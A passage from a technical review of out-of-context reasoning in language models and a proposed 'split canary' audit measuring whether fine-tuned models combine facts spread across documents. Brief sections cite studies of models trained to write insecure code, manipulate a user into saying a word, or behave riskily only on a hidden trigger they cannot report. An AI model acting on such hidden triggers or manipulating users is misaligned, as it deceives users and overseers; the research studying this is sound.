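The hidden cities also had to be famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models' bias toward the better-known city outweighed the distance data. An auditor who chose an obscure hidden value could therefore miss learning that had occurred.

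### Swapping the names

A model might answer "Paris" often just because Paris is famous. The researchers corrected for this in open-ended questions by keeping the answer fixed and shuffling the names in the questions. If a model answers "Paris" as often for City 93524 as for City 50337, its correct answers are no evidence that it has identified either city. A model that had learned which five cities were hidden, but not which code name belonged to which, would score about 20% on both the real and the shuffled questions. An auditor could swap names between canaries in the same way.

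Most of the multiple-choice scores in Locations are compared with those of the same model before fine-tuning, which is a weaker test. Suppose a question asks which country City 50337 is in, and the wrong options are the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom. A model that had learned only that one of the hidden cities is in France would choose France, without linking it to City 50337. The 57% score on food has the same problem. The researchers also wrote questions that avoid it by taking their wrong options from the other four hidden cities. But the 56% score for naming the city is the clearer result, because shuffling the names tests the link directly.

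### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks have more abstract hidden values:

| Task | Hidden value | Contents of one training document |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | How often a named coin lands heads | One flip |
| Functions | The rule behind a named function, such as x + 14 | One input and its output |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five possible rules are in use, with no names given | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two rules |
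| Parity Learning | Whether each of eight named variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even |

Coins is the clearest case in which a model has to use many documents. Some models trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of one that did so 80% of the time. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell these coins apart with 90% confidence. When the researchers asked which figure was right, every model preferred 80%, but the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the probabilities the models gave each answer to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, even though the models' top answers didn't reveal it.

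In Functions, GPT-3.5 could often write a correct Python definition of a function, but its success varied widely, even between similar functions. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and x + 5 almost never. For x + 5 it often answered x + 2 or x + 3, so it had at least learned that the function added a small number.

The researchers also tested whether the model could combine two functions it had inferred. They gave it practice with eight of the functions and tested it on others. Chaining two newly learned values was again hard, and the model beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another. It beat the baseline by 20% when it had to add or subtract their outputs.

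In another version, the researchers drew constants at random between −1,000 and 1,000, and the model could still define functions such as x + 883. Every function in this version added or subtracted a constant, so a single document with the input 10 and the output 893 reveals the constant. The result is evidence that a model can state a rule it learned from examples, but not that it combined documents to recover a random value.

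Parity Learning has a milder form of the same problem. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, but a variable could appear twice in the same sum, which cancelled its effect on whether the sum was odd. For example, A + B + B + C + C is odd exactly when A is 1. If sums of four, five and six variables were equally common, about 6% of the documents revealed one variable's value in this way. The model may have combined the other documents, but it could have learned the values without doing so.

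Mixture of Functions tests whether a model can infer a hidden value that has no name. GPT-3.5 did poorly at identifying both rules out of the five, though better than the baseline, and had some success at saying how many rules there were. A single document can reveal one rule, so a model needs two documents only to identify both.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at predicting the training data, so the improvement came from what it could do with the hidden value. This suggests that newer models would do better still, but larger models don't always do better. In Parity Learning, Llama 3 8B was better than Llama 3 70B at stating the variables' values directly.

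### The same documents in the prompt

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, by putting up to 200 training documents relevant to each question in the prompt. They didn't let the model write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models in every task and essentially failed in Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. More examples hardly helped, although 200 flips are enough in principle to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 95% confidence. With documents in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 in Locations, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

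This is the reverse of the two-hop results, where models did much better when both facts were in the prompt. It also suggests when the inference happens. If GPT-3.5 can't identify a city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling distances from its weights while it answers. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the hidden values during fine-tuning, which agrees with Evans's view that part of the reasoning can happen during training.

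The comparison is limited because the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate learning from training data and did not try to find better prompts. A model that could write out its reasoning might also have located the city from a few distances.

### From behavior to an explanation

A hidden value can also be the explanation for a set of observations. Inferring the most likely explanation is called abduction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but included no examples of them. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

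After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when the prompt contained no replies. It didn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and after Axolotl's replies it called itself Axolotl less often than it did with no replies. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of abduction.

In this test, only the descriptions came from training. A second experiment also put the observations in the training data. After learning the descriptions, GPT-4o went through seven rounds of fine-tuning on replies in which a rising share of words began with vowels. The share in its own replies reached 50% after four rounds, while a model that had not trained on the descriptions needed seven rounds. For the first five rounds, GPT-4o also called itself Axolotl more often than it had before this fine-tuning, with no examples in the prompt. The rate peaked after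 the second round and later fell below its starting level, perhaps because the model was forgetting the descriptions.

The change in name is modest evidence that the model connected replies from one stage of training with descriptions from another. The faster learning is harder to interpret, because the comparison model had trained on no descriptions. Any text about answering in words that begin with vowels might make the habit easier to learn, whether or not it mentions Axolotl. A comparison model trained on the same descriptions with the names removed would have helped separate these effects.

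### A constant direction

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They trained Gemma 3 12B on Locations, Functions, and a task in which a model learns to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices and then has to describe its own attitude to risk. They fine-tuned with LoRA, often on just one layer.

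LoRA's added weights change the model's hidden state at each token. Wang and colleagues compared the changes at 20 tokens of a training example with those at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the changes lay along the same line, whatever the text was about. Fine-tuning had done little more than add a fixed list of numbers v, called a steering vector, to the hidden state h:

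h′ = h + v

The researchers then trained the vector directly, without LoRA. For Locations and Functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name. On these tasks and the risk task, the vectors did at least as well as LoRA on questions unlike the training data.

Their explanation is that the model already represents Tokyo and can already use that representation to answer questions about distances, food and much else. Training finds a vector that makes the code name act like "Tokyo", so the model needs no further training to answer the food question. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models that learned to write insecure code or to trick a user into saying a particular word. A single trained vector was enough for the models to describe these habits about as well as they did after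 LoRA fine-tuning of one layer. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were unrelated, so there was no general "describe yourself" direction.

The evidence for hidden cities is weaker than the evidence for risky behavior. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, Gemma almost completely failed the Locations and Functions tests. Training a single layer had some success for Tokyo, but only in layers 14 to 16. The vectors are also hard to interpret. One for safe behavior pointed toward words such as "cautious" and "lowering", but the one for Tokyo pointed toward unrelated word fragments.

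Such a vector can be made in an obvious way, by subtracting the code name's hidden state from the real concept's. This worked in early layers, but in Functions the trained vectors looked nothing like this difference, and different training runs produced different vectors. Several directions can apparently have the same effect, so an auditor could not confirm that a model had learned a hidden value just by looking for one expected vector.

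A fixed vector may also explain trigger-dependent behavior poorly. Gemma learned to make risky choices only when a trigger was present, but neither LoRA nor a steering vector enabled it to report having the trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which builds on the vector explanation, notes that these effects weaken when a trigger hides the behavior.

### Whether this is inference

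If the explanation is right, a model asked about City 50337 treats the code name roughly as it would treat "Paris" when it answers, rather than weighing distances against each other. Critics can reasonably say that "reasoning" overstates this, since all training adjusts weights to fit data.

For an audit, the choice of word matters less than whether the answer depends on several documents together. In Locations it does, because no single distance determines the vector. Many documents shape the vector during training, and although the result is a single association stored before anyone asks a question, this still meets the definition of cross-document integration.

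The vector explanation does weaken the stronger claim that the model reasons about its evidence. A model that reasoned might notice that two distances contradict each other, or explain why the hidden city can't be Osaka, but the five tasks don't test for either ability. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models draw conclusions from new facts by associating concepts, whether or not they are causally connected, and that this mechanism produces both correct generalizations and false ones. An auditor should therefore expect some models to attach a hidden value to the wrong name, and count those errors too.

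### Maps learned from scratch

The vector explanation assumes that the model already knows about Tokyo. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied small transformers that started with no such knowledge. The training data identified 5,075 real cities only by number. A typical item gave the distance between two cities, and six other tasks covered relations such as angles, compass directions and whether two lines between cities cross. No item contained a city's coordinates.

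The models nevertheless learned a map. Park could recover most cities' coordinates from the hidden states with a simple linear formula, and in a model trained on all seven tasks, the outline of the world map was visible even without fitting a formula. These models had no existing concept of Tokyo to link to a number, so they must have built up the locations from the observations.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task model on them. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the new cities only in distance questions, whereas fine-tuning on angles let it use them in all seven tasks. Adding distances to other fine-tuning data made errors in the recovered coordinates nearly ten times as large as in models fine-tuned without distances. When the same cities were in the pretraining data, the model located them as accurately as any others.

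The kind of observation therefore matters as well as the number. A model can predict every planted observation correctly and still store the hidden value in a form it can't use to answer other questions. This is consistent with the success of GPT-3.5, which trained on compass directions as well as distances and already knew a great deal of geography. As with two-hop questions, a negative result after fine-tuning is weak evidence about pretraining. Park's models were small and handled only geometry, so we can't infer from them how a large language model would treat similar clues scattered through ordinary text.

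### Why observations add up

The difference between inferring a value and chaining two facts comes down to what training rewards. Suppose that v is the vector a model adds at the code name City 50337, and ℓᵢ(v) is its loss on the i-th observation. Training tries to minimize the total:

L(v) = ℓ₁(v) + ℓ₂(v) + … + ℓₙ(v)

Every term depends on the same vector v for the code name. Training on the distance from Sydney moves v toward vectors that make the code name act like a place 16,900 km from Sydney, and training on the distance from Santiago moves it toward those for places 11,800 km from Santiago. Paris fits both distances, while most other places fit at most one. Over thousands of documents, the adjustments toward Paris add up and the others largely cancel out. The model also keeps training on new observations, and having already located the city helps it predict them much more than memorizing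 earlier distances would.

The loss for the two locker sentences has a different structure:

L = ℓ(Mara's locker is blue) + ℓ(the blue locker's code is 4831)

The model can bring both terms close to zero by learning each sentence separately. Linking Mara to 4831 as well wouldn't lower either term further, so training doesn't directly encourage that link. The link may arise as a side effect of how the model stores the facts, but the two-hop experiments showed that it often doesn't.

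More copies of the two sentences would not change this, because they would only repeat the same two terms. A third document could change it if its wording depended on Mara's code. For example, if the document gave the sum of the code's digits, the model could predict that sum better by linking Mara to 4831. Training on many different clues of this kind would favor 4831 for her, even if no document stated her code.

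## How a secret can be split across documents and scored

No published audit appears to plant a random secret across several documents and measure whether a model can reconstruct it. The closest work tests fine-tuned models on questions that span documents. *EmbGen* (2026) introduces a method for generating fine-tuning data from a collection of texts and evaluates it on sets of 250 questions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that often require information from several passages or documents. These answers aren't chosen at random, so the chance of guessing them correctly is unknown.

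A split-canary audit is therefore still a proposal. The auditor has to decide how to divide the secret and what to compare the model's answer with. Ordinary exposure, the obvious choice for the comparison, gives badly wrong results for the locker example.

### Four ways to divide a secret

| Construction | Sample documents |
|---|---|
| Chain | "Mara Venn's locker is the blue one." "The blue locker's code is 4831." |
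| Random shares | "Mara Venn's morning number is 7352." "Mara Venn's evening number is 7479." |
| Two clues | "Mara Venn's locker is blue." "Mara Venn's locker is on the fifth floor." |
| Noisy observations | "Mara Venn's code is above 3310." "Mara Venn's code is below 6127." Many more like these, some of them false |

A **chain** is the closest to a real leak, because each half is a harmless sentence that someone might actually write. The model has to retain both facts and use one to look up the other, and models are bad at that lookup when the facts are invented. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a further reason to expect failure. A standard transformer trained to predict every token, as language models are, answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

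They also designed looped transformers that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token. Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when training covered only the answer. When training covered every token, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts. If ordinary language models behave similarly, an auditor who tests only the finished model could miss integration that was present earlier. Testing several checkpoints would therefore be worthwhile.

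Newer models aren't always better at chaining. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of two-step questions about natural facts without chain of thought, and that the later Opus 4.5 did worse. An auditor should also ask the audited model some questions like these, because the auditor can conclude less from a low score on planted chains if the model can hardly chain any facts.

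Each person in a chain needs their own locker. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on groups of invented people who shared two unrelated facts, such as a sport and a kind of music. The training data stated both facts for a fifth of the people and only the first fact for the rest. The models tended to assign the second fact to everyone in the group. The expected kind of music had an average rank between 1.2 and 2.3 among ten candidates, compared with 5.5 for guessing. If Mara and Tom shared the blue locker and a document stated Tom's code, a model could give Mara the same code without using the sentence about the locker's code. Lockers in a large audit would need invented names because colors would soon run out.

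**Random shares.** Cryptographers call this idea secret sharing. The auditor draws the code and the morning number independently, each from 0000 to 9999, then picks the evening number so that the last four digits of the morning and evening numbers' sum match the code. Here 7352 + 7479 = 14,831, which gives 4831.

For any morning number a and any code c, exactly one evening number works, so

Pr(code = c | morning number = a) = 1/10,000

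The same is true of the evening number. A model that has learned only one of the documents can't beat chance, so one that reliably does must be using both. No document states Mara's code. The question can include the rule for adding, because the rule isn't secret.

The drawback is that, to answer directly, the model has to recall two four-digit numbers and add them in one forward pass. The models in *Connecting the Dots* had only modest success at adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions they had learned, even after practice with other functions. A model could therefore fail because it can't do the addition, which the auditor can check by putting both numbers in the prompt. One-digit shares would make the addition easy, but the maximum exposure would fall to 3.3 bits, so the auditor would need more people to get a clear result.

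A secret can be split into two clues. Suppose a building has 64 lockers, one of each of eight colors on each of eight floors, and the secret is which locker belongs to Mara. Knowing either its color or its floor leaves eight candidates, but knowing both leaves one. The model also has to know every locker's color and floor, so the auditor has to plant those facts too. They should appear in both directions, because a model that has learned "the Ostrel locker is blue" may be unable to name the blue lockers, a problem known as the reversal curse.

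**Noisy observations.** Here each document compares Mara's code with a randomly chosen number, and one comparison in five is false. A comparison with error rate q carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information, which is 0.28 bits at q = 0.2. Identifying one code out of 10,000 takes 13.29 bits, so even an ideal reader would need at least 48 documents. A language model would probably need far more, since the hidden cities in *Connecting the Dots* took about 5,000 each.

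Training rewards integration here, as it does with the hidden cities, but the model also has to represent a position on a number line and turn it into four exact digits. The successful experiments mostly used hidden values the model already knew well, such as Paris, so an arbitrary number may be harder.

The answer must not already be in the data, whichever construction the auditor chooses. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes a suitable filter for ordinary canaries, which rejects any secret that appears word for word in the fine-tuning data, alone or with its context. The paper also reports how improbable each secret was under the model before fine-tuning. Any four-digit number will appear somewhere in a large corpus, so for locker codes the auditor would instead check that no other document links 4831 to Mara or to the blue locker.

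### Why ordinary exposure misleads for a chain

Ordinary exposure ranks Mara's code among all 10,000 possible codes. As the earlier example with 50 planted codes showed, the model may rank her code above the unseen codes even when the question is about someone else.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a mechanism that could cause this. They studied how Pythia-2.8B, an open model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, respond mostly to the words "is in the country of". These heads raise the scores of many countries almost regardless of the subject, here the Colosseum. After training on many lockers, similar heads might raise the scores of all the planted codes whenever the model is asked for a locker code. The paper gives preliminary evidence that these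 heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the problem may be smaller there.

The size of the false signal is easy to estimate. Suppose the auditor plants m codes, and the model ranks all of them above the unseen codes but has no idea which belongs to whom. The average exposure is then about

log₂(|R| / m) + 1.44

where |R| is the number of possible codes and 1.44 is the average for pure guessing. With 1,024 planted codes of four digits, this is 4.7 bits. With six-digit codes, it is 11.4 bits, even though the model hasn't integrated anything. Longer codes are usually better for a canary because they are harder to guess, but here they make the error worse.

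Comparing the model before and after training has the same flaw. Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, measure the leakage of a secret as log(p₁/p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are its probabilities after training on data with and without it. This works for a secret planted whole, but when the secret is split across a chain of documents, the one about the blue locker could raise the probability of 4831 by itself. Stock and colleagues also point out that training on "dog drinks water" can make "cat drinks milk" more likely because the model learns the general pattern, and a model would also learn a pattern from a thousand sentences about lockers and codes.

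Choosing candidates that look like the secret isn't enough to solve this. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) audits small models for computer security teams, using canaries such as network addresses. It ranks each canary against 100 variants of the same format, which often share part of the address. This keeps a model from scoring well just by learning what the addresses look like. But the study didn't plant the variants, so a code planted in a chain would still have an advantage over candidates like these.

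### Ranking among equally frequent codes

The auditor can fix this by ranking Mara's code only against the codes planted for other people. Each code should appear equally often, in the same range of wordings and at similar points in training. Mara's code then has no general advantage over the others, so a high rank for her code but not for other people's suggests that the model has linked it to her.

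This also helps prevent the shortcuts that Yang, Kassner and colleagues try to exclude from tests on natural facts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The model can't do well by guessing a common answer because all the answers are equally frequent, and it never sees the name and the code together because the halves are planted in separate sequences.

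Suppose the auditor plants 1,024 chains, each with its own person, locker and code, and asks about 200 of the people. The other chains supply candidates, and the auditor can save them for other tests. For each person,

exposure = log₂ 1,024 − log₂ rank = 10 − log₂ rank

The maximum score is 10 bits. Without integration, the average is about 1.44 bits, and individual scores have a standard deviation of about the same size, so the standard error of the average over 200 people is about 1.44 / √200, or 0.10. Without integration, an average above about 1.6 would occur by chance in about 5% of audits.

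This test can detect quite weak integration. If the model completely joined four of the 200 chains and guessed on the rest, the expected average would be 1.61. If it always ranked the right code somewhere in the top half but could not narrow it down further, the average would be 2.43, about ten standard errors above the baseline. In that second case, the model's first choice would be right for fewer than one person in 200 on average, so an auditor who counted only correct answers would almost certainly miss this integration.

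As with ordinary exposure, familiar codes such as 1234 can still hide a weak link between Mara and her code. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting each code's average score over all the tested names:

d(name, code) = log₂ p(code | name) − average of log₂ p(code | n) over all tested names n

Ranking the codes by d shows which ones the model favors for Mara in particular. *Truth Serum* made a similar correction with reference models, but this one needs no extra training.

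The codes should also have the same number of tokens, so that none is more probable just because it is shorter. Schwarzschild and colleagues separated the digits with commas, as in "2,8,9,3", which made each digit a separate token.

An audit of this size is practical in pretraining. With 64 copies of each half, 1,024 chains need 131,072 documents. At 50 tokens each, that is about 6.6 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Wei and colleagues planted in their pretraining data. Canaries could, however, displace much of the ordinary task data in a small fine-tuning set. In the image experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues, canaries that appeared 128 times each made up 46% of the 10,000 training examples. For a set that small, an auditor would need fewer chains or fewer copies.

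### Shuffling the codes

The standard error of 0.10 assumes that the 200 ranks are independent, but they aren't, because all the people share one candidate set. If the model favors 4831 for everyone, Mara's score rises and other people's codes move down their lists. Jagielski similarly warns that independence is only a convenient assumption for ordinary canaries. In the extreme case where the model ranks the codes identically for every name, the standard error is about 0.09. In other cases it is harder to calculate.

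A permutation test avoids the calculation:

1. Score all 1,024 codes for each of the 200 names, which takes 204,800 scores, and compute the average exposure of the true codes.
2. Randomly shuffle the 200 true codes among the 200 names and compute the average again, using the scores from step 1.
3. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the true one.
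4. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, the chance of such a high average if the model had not linked names to codes.

The test is valid because the auditor paired people with lockers, and lockers with codes, at random. If the model has integrated nothing, the true pairing is no more likely to score high than any shuffled pairing. For example, if the model ranks the codes identically for every name, shuffling doesn't change the average, and the p-value is 1.

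Balesni and colleagues did an informal version of this by comparing the loss on the correct cities with the loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. *Connecting the Dots* also used shuffled names as a baseline for freely written answers. With 19 hidden functions, this baseline is 1/19 if the model always answers with one of the 19 definitions, but it is lower, and so too easy to beat, if the model sometimes writes something irrelevant. Ranking a fixed set of codes avoids this problem because every name gets a complete ranking.

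The auditor can run the same test on log-probabilities instead of ranks, comparing the average for the true codes with the average after shuffling. This keeps information that ranks discard, such as the margin by which the right code came first, but a few extreme values can dominate the average.

Scoring answers that follow a chain of thought takes one more step, because the probability of the code depends on what the model has already written. The auditor can sample several chains of thought for each name, score every code as the final answer after each chain, and average each code's probability across the chains before ranking the codes. The shuffling then works as before.

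### Why subtracting both single effects fails

Either clue alone helps the model rank Mara's code among the planted ones, whereas half of a chain alone does not. The auditor therefore has to separate the effect of combining the clues from the effect of knowing one, by comparing people for whom the training data contains both clues, one clue or neither.

The standard way to measure a joint effect in statistics is the interaction. It takes the score with both documents, subtracts the score with each one alone, and adds back the score with neither:

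interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

A positive value should mean that the documents do more together than they do separately. With exposure, this can give the wrong answer.

Consider the 64 lockers and a model that uses the clues perfectly. If the clues leave k lockers, the model ranks those k above all the others, and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere among them. The average exposure is

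log₂ 64 − (1/k) × log₂(k!)

With no clues, k is 64 and the average exposure is about 1.38 bits. With one clue, k is 8 and the average is about 4.09 bits. With both, k is 1 and the exposure is 6 bits, the maximum. The interaction is 6 − 4.09 − 4.09 + 1.38, or about −0.8, so a model that has combined the clues perfectly gets a negative score.

The reason is that each average combines information and luck. One clue reduces 64 candidates to 8, which is 3 bits of information, and two clues provide 6 bits. The information cancels in the interaction, since 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. Luck is the bonus from codes or lockers that rank well by chance, and it shrinks as fewer candidates remain. It is 1.38 bits with no clue, 1.09 with one and zero with both, so the interaction is 0 − 1.09 − 1.09 + 1.38 = −0.8.

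The right comparison is with the best score from a single document:

integration score = both − the higher of (first only, second only)

For the two clues, this is 6 − 4.09, or about 1.9 bits. It directly answers whether the model does better with both documents than it could with either one. The table shows the results for a model with perfect recall and perfect integration, assuming for the chain that every code stays equally frequent in all versions:

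| Construction | Neither document | Best single document | Both documents | Interaction | Gain over best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 1,024 planted codes | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.00 | 8.56 | 8.56 |
| Random shares, 10,000 codes | 1.44 | 1.44 | 13.29 | 11.85 | 11.85 |
| Two clues, 64 lockers | 1.38 | 4.09 | 6.00 | −0.80 | 1.91 |

The two measures agree for chains and random shares because one document alone doesn't help. They disagree only when one document does help, and the interaction can then miss real integration. The higher of two measured averages is more likely to have been raised by chance, so picking it errs slightly on the safe side by making the test too strict.

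The maximum gains also differ between constructions, so an auditor shouldn't compare raw scores across them. A gain of 1.9 bits is a perfect score for the two clues but only about a fifth of the maximum for the chain.

With noisy observations, one document can sometimes reveal a lot. A true statement that Mara's code is above 3310 leaves 6,689 possible codes, so it gives only about 0.6 bits of information. But if someone else's code is 0120, a true statement that it is below 0200 leaves just 200 codes and gives about 5.6 bits. The auditor should calculate the most that any one document could reveal about each code, and choose comparison numbers that keep this amount small. The auditor can also check whether the score rises with the number of different observations, because a model that relied on one unusually informative document would not keep improving.

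### Two clues without chaining

A model can find the right locker from two clues without doing anything most people would call reasoning. Suppose training has separately linked Mara's name to blue lockers and to the fifth floor. The first link adds 3 bits to the score of each of the eight blue lockers, and the second adds 3 bits to each of the eight lockers on the fifth floor. Mara's locker is the only one in both groups, so it gets 6 bits, while 14 others get 3 and the remaining 49 get none. Hers ranks first, although the model never used an intermediate result to look anything up.

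Chughtai and colleagues found that models recall ordinary facts in a similar way. For the Colosseum, attention heads that respond to the subject raise the scores of answers such as Italy and Rome, while heads that respond to the relation raise the scores of Italy, Spain and other countries. Most of these contributions are too weak or too general to determine the answer alone, but their sum is highest for Italy. Since models already combine evidence this way to recall single facts, combining two clues may well be easier for them than following a chain.

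In an even simpler case, one document gives the first digit of a two-digit code and another gives the second. The model writes each digit after recalling the document that contains it, so no single step uses both documents. The log-probability of the code is the sum of the two digits' log-probabilities.

These answers still count as cross-document integration, because no single document supports them. The distinction hardly matters for privacy, since anyone who asks the model learns which locker is Mara's, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model can reason its way to a deleted fact. Success with two clues is weak evidence that it can, and success with a chain or with random shares is much stronger evidence.

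For this reason, an auditor should plant chains and two-clue canaries in the same training run, with different people in each. If there is room for only one kind, it should be chains, because they are closer to the leaks people worry about. But on current evidence, a model will often fail to connect a chain of invented facts when it answers directly, and results from the two-clue canaries can help explain why. If the model gains from the second clue but doesn't link Mara to 4831, it can retain separate facts about a person and add up their effects, so the likely obstacle is the lookup through the locker. If it gains from neither clue, the auditor should first check whether it remembers the individual documents.

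## Which controls separate integration from other causes

A model that gives 4831 as Mara Venn's locker code may have combined two documents or reached the answer another way. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do the second when the facts are in the prompt. They gave three recent models questions that require several facts, then removed one of the facts and asked again. On three standard benchmarks, only 17% to 27% of the answers that had been correct with all the facts became wrong.

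As a control, the researchers removed background text about as long as a needed fact. On one benchmark, accuracy was 87.4% with the full text, 87.3% without some of the background and 65.4% without a needed fact. They then rebuilt the questions with invented names and false trails that led to wrong answers. For example, the correct trail went from a man to his son's manuscript and then to the museum that displays it, while a false trail went through his nephew's manuscript to another museum. On these questions, removing a needed fact made 94% of the previously correct answers wrong.

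A split canary already uses invented names and includes other people's lockers as distractors. To test what changes when one fact is missing, the auditor can leave that fact out of training for some people, chosen at random, because deleting it from a trained model is difficult.

### Six groups of people

The auditor invents 1,536 people and randomly draws a locker and a different four-digit code for each. Another random draw puts 256 people in each of six groups. The table shows what the training documents would contain if Mara were in each group:

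| Group | Documents about Mara | Documents about 4831 | What the group checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Her locker is the blue one | It is the blue locker's code | Whether the model combines the halves |
| First half only | Her locker is the blue one | It opens a locker with no stated owner | Leaks in the documents about people |
| Second half only | She signed for a parcel | It is the blue locker's code | Shared wording and telling names |
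| Neither half | She signed for a parcel | It opens a bicycle lock | Mistakes in the random draws or test questions |
| One document | Her locker is the blue one, and its code is 4831 | The same document | Whether the model learns the link when it reads both halves together |
| Stated outright | Her locker code is 4831 | The same document | Whether the dose is high enough for a whole secret |

The documents about the parcel, the bicycle lock and the ownerless locker keep the frequencies of names and codes equal. With 64 copies of each document, every name and every code appears 64 times, whatever the group. Without these extra documents, 4831 would be missing from the training data whenever Mara was in the first-half-only group, and the model might rank it low for that reason alone. The separate-documents group would then score higher even if the model had not combined information across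 documents.

The auditor ranks each person's code only against the other codes in the same group. Codes in the stated-outright group always appear with a person's name, so in a combined ranking the model might favor them for any name and push the other groups' codes down. Within a group of 256, the maximum exposure is 8 bits and guessing gives an average of about 1.4 bits. If the model is guessing, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.13 bits, so a gap of more than 0.25 bits is unlikely to be luck.

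The groups with one half or neither should all score about 1.4 bits. If the first-half-only group scores higher, a document has probably leaked the codes. This could happen if the auditor gave the full list of people and codes to a language model that wrote the documents. The auditor should search the planted text for any document outside the last two groups that contains both a person's name and that person's code. The search should include altered copies, since these can also strengthen memorization.

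### Results that look like integration

Document packing, the usual practice of joining documents in one training sequence, can let the model read both halves of a canary together. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested how packing affects models' answers to questions that each require several Wikipedia articles. They continued training small Llama and Gemma models on the articles, with each sequence containing either one article or several listed for the same question. They then taught the models to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering. On one set of questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 57% with one article per sequence, 65% with two, 68% with six and 63% with ten.

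Packing two articles per sequence raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 60.1% to 65.7%. The gain seems to come largely from reading the articles together, since accuracy was only 60.3% when the model couldn't use one article while reading the other. In a run with smaller batches, however, about half of the gain remained under this restriction. The experiment used real articles and let the models write out what they recalled, so it doesn't show how much packing would help with direct answers about invented people.

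Accidental packing is a much bigger problem in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A corpus of 100 billion tokens fills about 49 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. If 64 copies of each half are placed at random, the expected number of shared sequences is 64 × 64 / 49,000,000, or less than 0.0001 per person. A fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens fills only about 4,900 sequences, which raises the expected number to about 0.8 per person. Some developers pack related documents together on purpose, which would make these estimates far too low.

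The auditor can prevent this by allowing only one planted document per sequence, as in the Hubble models, or by blocking attention between documents. If the developer controls the packing, the auditor can ask for a record of the final sequences, exclude everyone whose halves appeared in the same sequence, and recalculate the score.

Shared wording can also make the model favor every planted code, but ranking within a group largely cancels this effect. The auditor can measure it by also ranking the codes against all 10,000 possibilities. If the second-half-only group scores as high as the separate-documents group, wording probably explains the whole result.

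A name can also reveal part of the answer. When Wei and colleagues invented people for the Hubble models, they chose names that suited each person's nationality to make the biographies more plausible. A model could guess a nationality from a name without having learned anything about the person. In the locker audit, a writer inventing people and lockers together might give Marina Shaw the Harbor locker. The model could guess her locker from her name and would need only the second document to find her code. Assigning lockers at random prevents such matches except by chance. The auditor can also ask the model the same questions before planting anything, to check whether it can already guess the answers.

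Other canaries can change how well a model retains each planted fact, so all six groups should share one training run, with the same doses and similar timing. Even then, the documents in the last two groups might teach the model to link people to codes in general. An auditor who finds integration should repeat the run without those two groups. If the effect disappears, the model may have needed examples that real training data wouldn't contain to integrate the facts.

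### Failures that hide integration

The simplest reason for a low score is that the model never learned one of the halves. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized some kinds of personal detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others. A model could therefore remember which locker is Mara's but no locker codes. The auditor should test each half separately, using both exposure and generated answers.

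The auditor can then calculate the joint score for the people whose halves the model recalled. This makes a low score easier to interpret, but it loses some of the benefit of randomization because the model's behavior determines who is included. The auditor should also report the score for the whole group.

If the model recalls neither half, the dose may be too low. The stated-outright group helps to check this. If the model can't produce Mara's code after training on it 64 times next to her name, we shouldn't expect it to infer the code from two documents at the same dose. The test must also be sensitive enough. In one of the larger Hubble models, Wikipedia passages with 4 copies had measurably lower loss than unseen passages, but a test of exact continuation found no difference until there were 16 copies.

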